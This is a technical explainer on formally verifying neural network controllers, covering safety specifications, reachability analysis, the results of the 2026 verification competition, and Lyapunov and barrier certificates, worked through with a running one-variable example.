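Contraction is a stronger relative of stability. It requires any two trajectories under the same disturbances to draw closer together, in some measure of distance d:

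d(x⁺, y⁺) ≤ ρ·d(x, y), with ρ < 1

In the running example, ρ is 0.5, so two plants that start at 1 and −1 are 2 apart, then 1, then 0.5. Contraction is useful when the target moves, because the effect of the starting state fades. However, contraction does not determine where the trajectories end up. If the network adds a constant error of 1 to every action, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + 1 + w. It still contracts at the same rate, but towards 2, which is outside the limit.

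### Goals and deadlines

A robot can avoid every fixed obstacle by never moving. To exclude this solution, designers often use a reach-avoid property, which requires every trajectory to enter a goal set G by a deadline without entering the unsafe set D. In a navigation task from the competition, a robot starts near (3, 3) and must be in a small box around (0, 0) after six seconds, with a square obstacle blocking the straight path.

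A system can reach a goal and then leave it. *Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (2022) treats staying as a further requirement. This requirement applies to a drone that should hold an altitude but may not apply to a robot that delivers a parcel.

Temporal logic can express such combinations in one formula. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write the reach-avoid property as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad, or "eventually in the goal, and always outside the bad region". Signal temporal logic adds time intervals and numerical limits. For example, the competition requires a pendulum's angle θ to lie between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start:

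G[0.5, 1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1)

This logic can also measure how well a trajectory meets a requirement, as Manganaris and colleagues explain. For "always below 400°F", the score is the smallest margin along the trajectory, so a peak of 390°F scores 10 and a peak of 405°F scores −5. Search tools can use the score to measure progress toward a violation.

A timed formula restricts a system's behavior only at the times it specifies. For example, in a task where a cart balances a pole, the formula requires the cart's position and the pole's angle to be almost exactly zero from the eighth to the tenth second. It sets no limits for the first eight seconds, so keeping the cart on its rail during that time would need a separate "always" requirement.

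### Allowing a small chance of failure

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. The strongest possible gust, for instance, would defeat any aircraft. In such cases, engineers can ask for a bound on the probability of failure:

P(the property holds) ≥ 1 − ε

The length of the period matters as much as ε. Suppose each gust in the running example has an independent 99.9% chance of staying within 0.1. The chance that every gust stays within 0.1 for 1,000 steps is only 37%. A larger gust may not push the plant over its limit, but the invariance proof does not cover that case. For a controller that acts once a second, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour allows, on average, fewer than three failures in ten trillion steps.

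*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee for a reach-avoid controller. Conformal prediction uses the results of a sample of runs to bound the result of a new one, and it assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the sample. Unlike a bound over all disturbances, the guarantee can fail when those conditions change, even if each new disturbance is small.

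### Properties of the network alone

A network-level property concerns a network's outputs for a set of inputs, without any plant. The best-known one is robustness, which requires the output to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Another, from the original analysis of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers compare tools for verifying such properties in a separate competition, VNN-COMP.

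Network-level robustness does not make a closed loop safe. A network that always outputs 0 is perfectly robust, since no input change affects its output, but in the running example it lets the plant drift away. Satisfying the turn rule does not guarantee safety either. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* explains that a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the networks advise a few seconds later. Its closed-loop analysis found collisions even when sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly and the intruder flew straight.

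A safe closed loop doesn't need a robust network either. For example, a network might push the plant by 0.2 towards the target whenever |x| is more than 0.0002, with a steep transition in between. A change of 0.0004 in its input can then reverse a full push. The interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is still invariant, because near the target a push in either direction leaves the plant well inside the interval.

Results about a network alone become useful once a plant model relates them to the closed loop. If a network's action is always within 0.1 of −0.7x, its error acts like extra disturbance. The interval |x| ≤ 0.4 is then invariant because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

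### Who chooses the unsafe set

Mathematics can't determine how close is too close, so for cars, regulators partly decide. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets the minimum following distance at the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that depends on that speed, according to a copy on Lexploria. In a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's expert noted that traffic rules govern the time gaps and that the regulation took its reference decelerations from another UN regulation.

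The competition's cruise-control rule instead uses a constant time gap of 1.4 seconds plus 10 metres, the same values as in an example model from the software company MathWorks, where users can change them. The rule is stricter than the UN regulation in one respect, because the regulation tolerates a gap that is temporarily too short when the lead car brakes, provided that the following car restores it at the next opportunity. A controller could therefore break the competition's rule and still comply with this part of the regulation.

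Aircraft need several limits at once. In flight tests on a modified F-16, Singletary and colleagues enforced acceleration limits, a minimum and maximum altitude, and a geofence, which is a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The competition's danger zone for collision avoidance between aircraft extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

A docking spacecraft has to touch its target, so the competition defines safety as a speed limit rather than a minimum distance. The limit is 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, where d is the distance to the target in metres, which allows about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact. In 2026, no tool proved that the spacecraft stays within this limit from every starting state. Even a complete proof would cover only the first 40 seconds, in which the spacecraft travels at most about 20 metres of its 99 to 150 metre journey.

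Insulin dosing needs a strict lower limit on glucose, because low glucose can quickly become dangerous. Insulin keeps working for hours and a pump can't remove it, so a patient whose glucose is still normal may already be outside the safe set. The upper limit has to be softer, since an ordinary meal can push glucose above it. Doctors commonly judge treatment by the share of time a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and they adjust the targets to the patient.

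For a power grid, stability is itself a safety requirement. The frequency has to stay close to 50 or 60 hertz and return to that value after a large power station fails. The region of attraction must therefore include the state just after the failure. Grid operators and regulators also limit how far frequency and voltage may stray during the recovery, because protective equipment disconnects generators and customers when either passes certain values.

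### Proving the wrong property

Hobbs and colleagues describe verification as answering "Did we build the system right?" and validation as answering "Did we build the right system?" A flawless proof can still verify the wrong property. The five-second cruise-control property is inadequate because its time limit is too short and it leaves out the car behind. A controller that braked hard at every opportunity would keep a large gap in front but could cause a rear-end crash.

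The description of the loop can also be wrong. In the competition's pendulum task, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and holds each action until the next. Three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled the network as acting continuously and found a trajectory that misses the deadline. Both results are correct for the loop that was modelled, but the designers meant the controller to hold its actions between updates.

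Evaluations of collision-avoidance systems often compare the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions but causes a few can still score well on this comparison. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* describes an encounter in which an aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks order a turn back into it, causing a collision. If designers consider such collisions unacceptable, they need a separate requirement that the system never turns a safe encounter into a dangerous one.

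## How can reachable sets show that a controller is safe for a fixed time?

Reachability analysis works step by step, computing sets that are guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can be in. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set before the time limit, no trajectory enters the unsafe set before then.

For a neural controller that acts at fixed intervals, each round of the calculation covers one sampling period:

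1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box. In the first round, these are the starting states.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the shape.
3. Push the states and actions through the plant's equations for one sampling period, holding each action constant. This gives one set that covers the whole period and another that covers its end.
4. Check whether the set for the whole period overlaps the unsafe set.
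5. If it doesn't, begin again from the set at the end of the period, until the time limit.

As in the oven example, the result is inconclusive if a reachable set overlaps the unsafe set. To show that the plant reaches a goal, the tool checks that the final set lies entirely inside the goal set. In both cases, the difficulty is keeping the sets tight enough for the check to succeed.

### Bounding one step

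Take the running example without disturbance, starting anywhere between −1 and 1, with the controller written as a network of two units:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x)

The two units add up to −0.7x, so the next state is 0.5x and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Nobody can simplify a network of several hundred units this way by hand, so tools rely on general rules.

The simplest rule is interval arithmetic, which gives every quantity its own range. Each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, while 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.9 and 1.9. This range is sound, but it is nearly four times too wide because interval arithmetic allows x to be 1 in the plant equation and −1 in the controller at the same time.

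Linear bounds avoid much of this error because they keep x in the formula. If x can lie anywhere from a to b, with zero in between, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. For x between −1 and 1 and a slope of 0.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Putting these bounds into the controller and then into the plant gives:

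−0.7x − 0.35 ≤ u ≤ −0.7x + 0.35

0.5x − 0.35 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.35

The next state therefore lies between −0.85 and 0.85. This range is still too wide, but it is enough to prove that the plant stays within 1 of its target, even with a disturbance of 0.1.

In this example, a slope of 1 gives the exact answer of ±0.5, and a slope of 0 gives a looser ±1.2. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so a tool can adjust the slopes to tighten its result without risking a false proof.

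For deeper networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output, as Li and colleagues explain. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with a line that bounds it from above or below, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. This takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training. The calculation can also include the plant's equations, so terms such as 1.2x and −0.7x still combine into 0.5x.

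### Splitting the set

Dividing the starting set also tightens the bounds. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the next state is exactly 0.5x and lies between 0 and 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 to 0, so together the halves give the true range of −0.5 to 0.5.

Branch and bound automates this. The tool computes bounds for the whole set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it cuts the set in two, bounds each part, and cuts again wherever the proof still fails. The property holds for the whole set once it holds for every part. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It can cut along the longest side of a box or along the variable that most affects the bound. It also searches for a counterexample before and during the splitting. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample,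 the result is inconclusive.

Splitting can't make up for very loose bounds. With separate intervals, the running example needs 140 equal parts to get within 0.01 of the true range. A plant with four state variables, each split into 140 parts, would need about 380 million parts in total. Linear bounds need only two parts in the running example because both units switch at the same point.

### How errors grow over time

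Each round starts from the set that the last round produced, including any states that the loop can't reach. In the running example, both kinds of bound scale with the width of the set, so their errors multiply. The table shows the largest possible distance from the target under each method, without splitting.

| Steps | True value | Linear bounds, slope 0.5 | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
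| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.44 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 613 |

After ten steps, the linear bound is about 200 times too wide. It can still prove that the plant stays within 1 of its target, but it can't prove that the plant has come within 0.01, even though it has.

The shape used to enclose the set also adds error. Suppose a plant has two state variables, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target while keeping it at the same distance. A square of states then becomes a tilted square of the same size. The smallest upright box that contains it is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step rotates this larger box. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

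Zonotopes avoid the problem for linear motion. A zonotope consists of a centre c plus fixed vectors g₁ to gₘ, each multiplied by its own factor ξ between −1 and 1:

x = c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ

To rotate or stretch the set, a tool only has to rotate or stretch the centre and the vectors, which is exact. The linear bounds on a ReLU fit into the same form, with one new factor for the error. In the running example, the starting interval is x = ξ₁, and the next state becomes:

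x⁺ = 0.5ξ₁ − 0.175ξ₂ + 0.175ξ₃

Its extremes are again ±0.85, but the formula still separates the part that depends on the starting state from the approximation error. The number of factors grows with every uncertain ReLU and every step, so tools occasionally have to merge some of them, which loses some accuracy.

Another variant, the hybrid zonotope, also has factors that can only be −1 or 1, which can represent whether a ReLU is on or off. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets when both the controller and the plant model are recurrent ReLU networks, which carry internal values from one step to the next. A set with k on-off factors can have up to 2ᵏ pieces. To limit the computation, Zhang and Xu fix the number of on-off factors and use ordinary linear bounds for the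 remaining units. They choose these units by the area of the triangle between each ReLU and its bounds.

### Curved dynamics between samples

Most plants are nonlinear, and they keep moving while the controller holds its action. Many tools handle both difficulties with Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an interval that contains the approximation error. For example, a pendulum's equation includes the sine of its angle. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, the sine equals the angle plus an error between −0.021 and 0.021.

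*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how such a model can enclose the motion over a short time. The tool builds a polynomial for the state by inserting an initial guess into the plant's equations, integrating, and repeating this with the result. It then guesses an error interval and puts the polynomial and the error through the same integration. If the resulting error lies inside the guessed interval, the enclosure is valid at every moment of that time, so the proof covers a car's motion between samples as well as its positions at them. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and tries again.

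The plant analysis and the network analysis also have to exchange their results. Shen and Chou point out that earlier tools often pass plain intervals, which discards the connection between state and action, as in the ±1.9 calculation. Their tool, DiffReach, passes linear formulas instead. They compared it with immrax, an interval-based tool, on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and immrax returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of trials.

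DiffReach has trouble with long periods too. In quadrotor tests up to five times longer than the standard ones, 42% of the continuous-time trials produced infinite sets. Splitting the sets along the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

### What the 2026 competition tools proved

In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server in the annual competition that supplied the cruise-control example. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets by multiplying their factors together. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals or many-sided shapes.

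The table gives the results that Sasaki and colleagues report, except for VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance benchmark. A number is how many seconds a tool took to prove the requirement. "Violated" means the tool found a trajectory that breaks the requirement, "open" means the result was inconclusive, and a dash means the tool has no result for that task.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
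|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Cart on a spring: stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Cart on a spring: reach a goal, tanh network | 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Cart on a spring: reach a goal, sigmoid network | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Simple car: reach a goal | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.65 | violated | 4.1 |
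| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 20 | open | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | 20 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | open | – | – | open |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | open |
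| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller set | open | – | – |

The results for immrax aren't fully comparable, because it models the network as acting continuously in every task, including the single pendulum. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in the immrax table, but in the text they describe the benchmark as verified.

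No tool was best at everything. CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that vary. On the double pendulum with the "less robust" network, however, CORA's result was inconclusive, while CROWN-Reach found a proof by splitting the starting set into 225 boxes and JuliaReach found one with 72. An engineer would do well to try several tools before concluding that a controller can't be verified.

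The airplane controller fails when every varying starting value is at its maximum, and each of the three tools found a violation within seven seconds. When a simulation finds a violation, CORA checks it again with reachable sets, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors.

In the unsolved docking task, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably over time, and the tool stopped after 95 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. A spacecraft at the nearest corner is 99 metres from its target and may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. An over-approximation of 2% would exceed that limit. JuliaReach did find a proof after the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a much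 larger margin.

Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard to verify, but because of the number of steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so verifying ten seconds takes 500 rounds of the calculation. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each state variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original starting set.

### What the limits mean for real machines

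All networks in the competition have at most five hidden layers and fewer than about a thousand units. The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 units, the docking spacecraft's has two of 256, and the simple car's has one of 500. These sizes are realistic for controllers with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Tools can analyse much larger networks when no plant is involved, so network size alone does not explain the open results. The repeated interaction between network and plant also makes the analysis difficult.

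The starting sets are a more serious restriction. The quadrotor's position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in every direction, but it always starts perfectly level and without rotation, so the proof doesn't cover a drone that a gust has just tilted. The simple car starts in a square with sides of 0.05, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01.

A proof for one small starting set is far from a proof for everyday operation. If the lengths above are in metres, covering a 10 by 10 metre car park at every heading would take about 25 million such sets for a single narrow range of speeds. At seven seconds each, the calculation would take more than five years on one machine. Better splitting and parallel computing could reduce this time a great deal, and larger starting sets may be possible in some regions.

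The time horizons are short too. No task except the cart and pole has more than 50 control steps, whereas the InnoCube satellite took 114 steps to turn to its target in its first test with a neural controller. For a manoeuvre with a clear end, such as docking or landing, a fixed time limit can be enough if the tool can compute reachable sets up to that limit. A cruise control that runs for hours needs either a reachable set that eventually fits inside an earlier one or a certificate without a time limit.

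Progress on these benchmarks has been slow lately. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which had five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved nearly the same tasks as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

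Two networks can compute the same actions and still differ in how hard they are to verify. In the running example, the controller could also be:

u = −0.7·ReLU(x + 2) + 1.4

For x between −1 and 1, this equals −0.7x, like the original. But x + 2 is always positive there, so the unit never switches off. Linear bounds then give the exact range of ±0.5 without splitting.

Training can make a network easier to verify. The competition's navigation task compares two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training, which represents the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusts the weights according to the network's output over the whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach's time fell from 135 to 22 seconds, and it needed 25 boxes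 instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller. All three tools did better with set-based training, but the comparison involves only one pair of networks on one task.

Shen and Chou train for small reachable sets directly. They add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = tracking loss + λ·log(1 + total width of the reachable sets)

λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training starts with a single step and gradually extends to longer periods, because early reachable sets can otherwise grow so large that training becomes unstable. In tests with 1,000 random starting sets, on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the penalty made the reachable sets much smaller and the networks only slightly less accurate. This may help more than a faster verifier when a team can still retrain its controller, but it can't help once the controller's weights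 are fixed.

### Working backwards

Reachability analysis can also work backward from a target, either the unsafe set or the goal, to find the earlier states that lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines two sets of such states for systems with disturbances. One contains the states that reach the target under at least one disturbance, and the other contains those that reach it under every disturbance.

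Suppose the target in the running example is |x| ≤ 0.3 and the disturbance of up to 0.1 is back. The plant is certain to land in the target after one step if 0.5|x| + 0.1 ≤ 0.3, which means |x| ≤ 0.4. It could land there if 0.5|x| − 0.1 ≤ 0.3, which means |x| ≤ 0.8. If the target is a goal, the plant is therefore certain to reach it only from |x| ≤ 0.4, but if the target is dangerous, the plant has to stay out of every state with |x| ≤ 0.8.

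To prove that the plant avoids danger, a tool has to over-approximate the states that may reach the unsafe set. But to prove that the plant reaches a goal, the tool has to under-approximate the states that must reach that goal, because wrongly including even one state could make the proof false.

Going backwards through a neural network is hard because many inputs can produce the same output. Akinwande and colleagues write the network and an enclosure of the plant's equations as an optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables representing the ReLUs. The solution is a box that contains all states that may reach the target. They then solve the problem again within this box, where the bounds are tighter. The final box had less than a fortieth of the volume of an earlier method's box for the simple car, and less than a 2,900th for attitude control.

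The method finds states that are guaranteed to reach a goal by sampling points, fitting a box among the successful ones and checking the whole box with forward analysis. For attitude control, even the fastest sampling version took about an hour and a half for five steps.

FABRIC combines both directions. It computes forward sets from the starting states for most of the time horizon and backward sets from the target for the last few steps. The plant reaches its goal if the last forward set lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal. It avoids the unsafe set if no forward set overlaps that set and the last forward set contains no state that may still enter it.

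For the simple car, FABRIC used 47 forward and three backward steps to complete each proof 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than forward analysis alone. But one forward run can prove that the car both reaches its goal and avoids danger, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster, with the largest speedup for the largest network. On the easier cart task, FABRIC was slower. For attitude control, it proved avoidance about 1.7 times faster, but took about twice as long as forward analysis alone to prove both properties. Combining forward and backward analysis therefore helps with some difficult problems but may not help with others.

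### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Tools that compute a new box at every step discard information about how that box depends on the starting state. *Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, an algorithm that can keep this information by treating all steps of the network and plant as one calculation. In the rotating example, it would express the state after two turns directly in terms of the starting state, so the box after the first turn would add no error.

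CLIPPER first computes boxes one step at a time, which takes little compute, and uses the longer calculation where a check fails. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split the starting set, split the range of a state at a later step, or separate the cases in which a ReLU is on and off. It makes the split that it estimates would improve the bound most. In a test with 96 parts, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

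On 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight. Six of CLIPPER's ten results are safety proofs. In the other four tasks the requirement does not hold, so "solved" there means that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two earlier tools that use binary variables, though those tools support only four of the tasks. CORA was faster for the simple car and both navigation controllers, probably because its zonotopes handle rotation better than CLIPPER's boxes. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking task.

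These times cannot be compared with those from the 2026 competition, because the test replaced each continuous plant with a simpler one that moves in discrete steps. At each step, the state changes by its current rate of change multiplied by the step length, which ignores how the rate varies during the step. This simplification can change whether a system meets its requirements, as well as the computing time. The single pendulum and two versions of the cart on a spring fail their requirements in the simplified test, although three competition tools proved the same requirements for the continuous pendulum and all four proved them for the continuous cart.

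## How can Lyapunov and barrier functions give guarantees with no time limit?

Reachability analysis calculates the plant's possible states step by step, so each extra second takes more computing time and can add error. For the cart and pole, ten seconds took 500 rounds of calculation. A certificate is a function of the state that replaces those rounds with a condition on a single step. If every step from a state in some region ends in that region, a plant that starts there never leaves, however long it runs. Lyapunov functions use this idea to prove that the plant converges to a target, and barrier functions to prove that it stays out of an unsafe set.

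### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction slowly brings to rest. For a plant that moves in steps and has the target x*, Li and colleagues state three conditions:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ above 0

Without disturbance, the running example has the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x. With V = x², the next value of V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step and κ is 0.75. If the plant starts at x = 1, V goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625, and is less than a millionth after ten steps.

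The states where V is at most some level c form a sublevel set. In the running example, c = 1 gives |x| ≤ 1. If the conditions hold throughout the set, V never increases from one step to the next, so a plant that starts in the set stays in it, which makes the set invariant. V also shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, so the plant converges from any state in the set, and the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

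The conditions have to hold on the entire sublevel set. In the earlier loop x⁺ = −0.9x with a wall at −0.5, a tool could check every state from −0.5 to 1 and find that V = x² falls at all of them except the target. A plant at 0.8 would still hit the wall, because its next state is −0.72. The largest sublevel set inside the checked range is |x| ≤ 0.5, and a plant that starts there is within 0.45 of the target after one step.

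With a disturbance w of up to 0.1, V is certain to fall only outside the invariant interval |x| ≤ 0.2. V can rise inside that interval, so the plant may not settle at the target.

### Barrier functions

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions for a barrier function B when the plant moves continuously:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state
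- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B falls along the trajectory wherever B(x) = 0

The plant can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because it would have to pass from a state where B is zero to states where B is positive, and B is falling at every state where it is zero. A plant that moves in steps could jump past the states where B is zero, so for such a plant the last condition must cover every state x with B(x) ≤ 0 and require that B(x⁺) ≤ 0 at the next state x⁺. In the running example with disturbance, B = x² − 1 meets this condition. If |x| is at most 1, the next state has magnitude at most 0.6, so B is at most −0.64 there.

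A barrier function can prove that a plant stays safe even if the plant doesn't converge to a target. The control law u = −2.2x gives the loop x⁺ = −x without disturbance, and B = x² − 1 proves that a plant starting within 1 of its target stays within 1 of it. No Lyapunov function exists for this loop, because V would have to decrease at each step, but the plant returns to the same state every two steps. If a Lyapunov function V proves convergence on the sublevel set V ≤ c and every unsafe state lies outside that set, then V − c is also a barrier function.

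Li and colleagues use the opposite sign, with a function h that is positive at safe states, and limit how fast it may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

Suppose h is a car's distance from a wall and α is 0.5 per second. The car may approach at up to 50 metres per second when it is 100 metres away, but only 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. Whether it can slow down that quickly depends on its brakes. A related condition therefore requires that, at each safe state, at least one action within the actuator's limits satisfies the inequality. Engineers can also use this condition to filter actions while the machine is running.

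### Checking a curved set with boxes

Sublevel sets are usually curved, but the verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. One workaround is to prove that V falls everywhere in a box and then find the largest sublevel set inside it. Li and colleagues warn that this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. For example, V may rise in a corner of the box that a plant starting in the sublevel set never reaches.

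They instead choose a level ρ and ask the verifier to prove that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x⁺ is also in the box
- V(x) ≥ ρ

The certified set S contains the states in the box where V is below ρ. States with V(x) ≥ ρ are outside S, so V doesn't have to decrease there. From any state in S, the plant moves to a state that is still in the box and has a lower V, or the same V if the plant is already at the target. The new state is therefore also in S, so S is invariant, and the plant converges to the target from every state in S.

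An example is the loop x⁺ = −0.9x with a wall at −0.5, using the box from −0.5 to 1, V = x², κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. States above about 0.55 satisfy V(x) ≥ 0.3. From every other state in the box, V falls to 81% of its value and the next state is between −0.5 and 0.45, inside the box. The certified set runs from −0.5 to about 0.55, which is almost the whole safe region of attraction.

The verifier treats the network, the plant and V as one function and uses branch and bound as before. A part of the box passes once the bounds prove either condition. According to Li and colleagues, switching from a Lyapunov condition to another kind of certificate usually requires changing only a few lines of code. For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues also require the motion to point inwards wherever the certified set touches a face of the box.

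### Training a controller together with its certificate

Someone has to propose V or B before a verifier can check it. Theorems guarantee that stable loops have Lyapunov functions under suitable conditions, but they generally don't show how to construct them (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*). Many researchers therefore train a second network alongside the controller to serve as the certificate.

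Zhao and colleagues did this early on for barrier functions. One of their examples is a car that moves at constant speed along a straight path. It starts within 1 unit of the path and within about 11 degrees of its direction, and must stay within 5 units and 90 degrees. The controller has one hidden layer of five neurons, and the barrier network has one hidden layer of ten. The training objective has a penalty for each of the three barrier conditions, which Zhao and colleagues evaluate on a grid of states, with 65,536 points for the full range of positions and angles. Training needs no simulated trajectories, because each condition concerns one state at a time.

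When the penalties reach zero, the conditions hold at the sampled states but could still fail between them. Zhao and colleagues therefore pass both networks to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and numerical conditions. They use it to search for a state that violates a barrier condition. If the solver proves that none exists, the car is safe for all time under the model. They found that controllers trained this way usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability, so they added terms to the objective.

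Later methods feed violations back into the training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, proceed as follows:

1. Train the controller to copy a linear-quadratic regulator designed for a linear approximation of the plant near its target.
2. Train V for this controller, so that it starts with a reasonable shape.
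3. Train both networks together. At regular intervals, start from random states, follow the gradient towards states where V rises most, and add the violations to the training data.
4. Ask a verifier to prove the decrease over the whole region. If it finds counterexamples, add them and return to step 3.

In the running example, training might begin with u = −0.1x and V = x². The loop is then x⁺ = 1.1x, and the search could find the counterexample x = 0.5, where V rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. Training on such states makes the controller push harder. Once the controller reaches u = −0.7x, no counterexamples are left, and a verifier can prove the decrease for every state in the region.

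Starting from a linear controller helps because joint training from random weights often fails to converge. A randomly initialized controller can make the plant unstable, in which case no V can satisfy the conditions.

Counterexamples are single states, so a network can satisfy the conditions at all of them by margins too thin for a verifier to confirm. Certified training addresses this by dividing the region into small boxes and using the verifier's bound for each box in the training objective. If training can't make a bound positive, the algorithm splits that box. Li and colleagues report that for a drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting controller and certificate were five times faster to verify than those trained on counterexamples alone.

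### Results on simulated plants

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used α,β-CROWN to verify learned controllers and Lyapunov functions for plants without disturbances. Wei and colleagues included bounded disturbances such as wind and friction. They limited how steep and curved the certificate network can be, which tightens the bounds on each box and so reduces the number of splits.

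The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for certificates with one hidden layer of 128 units. Each share is the fraction of the plant's state box that lies in an invariant region. The excluded radius is the radius of the ball around the target in which V need not decrease. A dash means they give no figure.

| Plant | State variables | Share, linear controller | Share, neural controller | Excluded radius | Time to verify the decrease |
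|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 23% | 72% | 0.3 | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 51% | 62% | 0.2 | 1.9 seconds |
| Abstract test system | 3 | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5 | 1.3 seconds |
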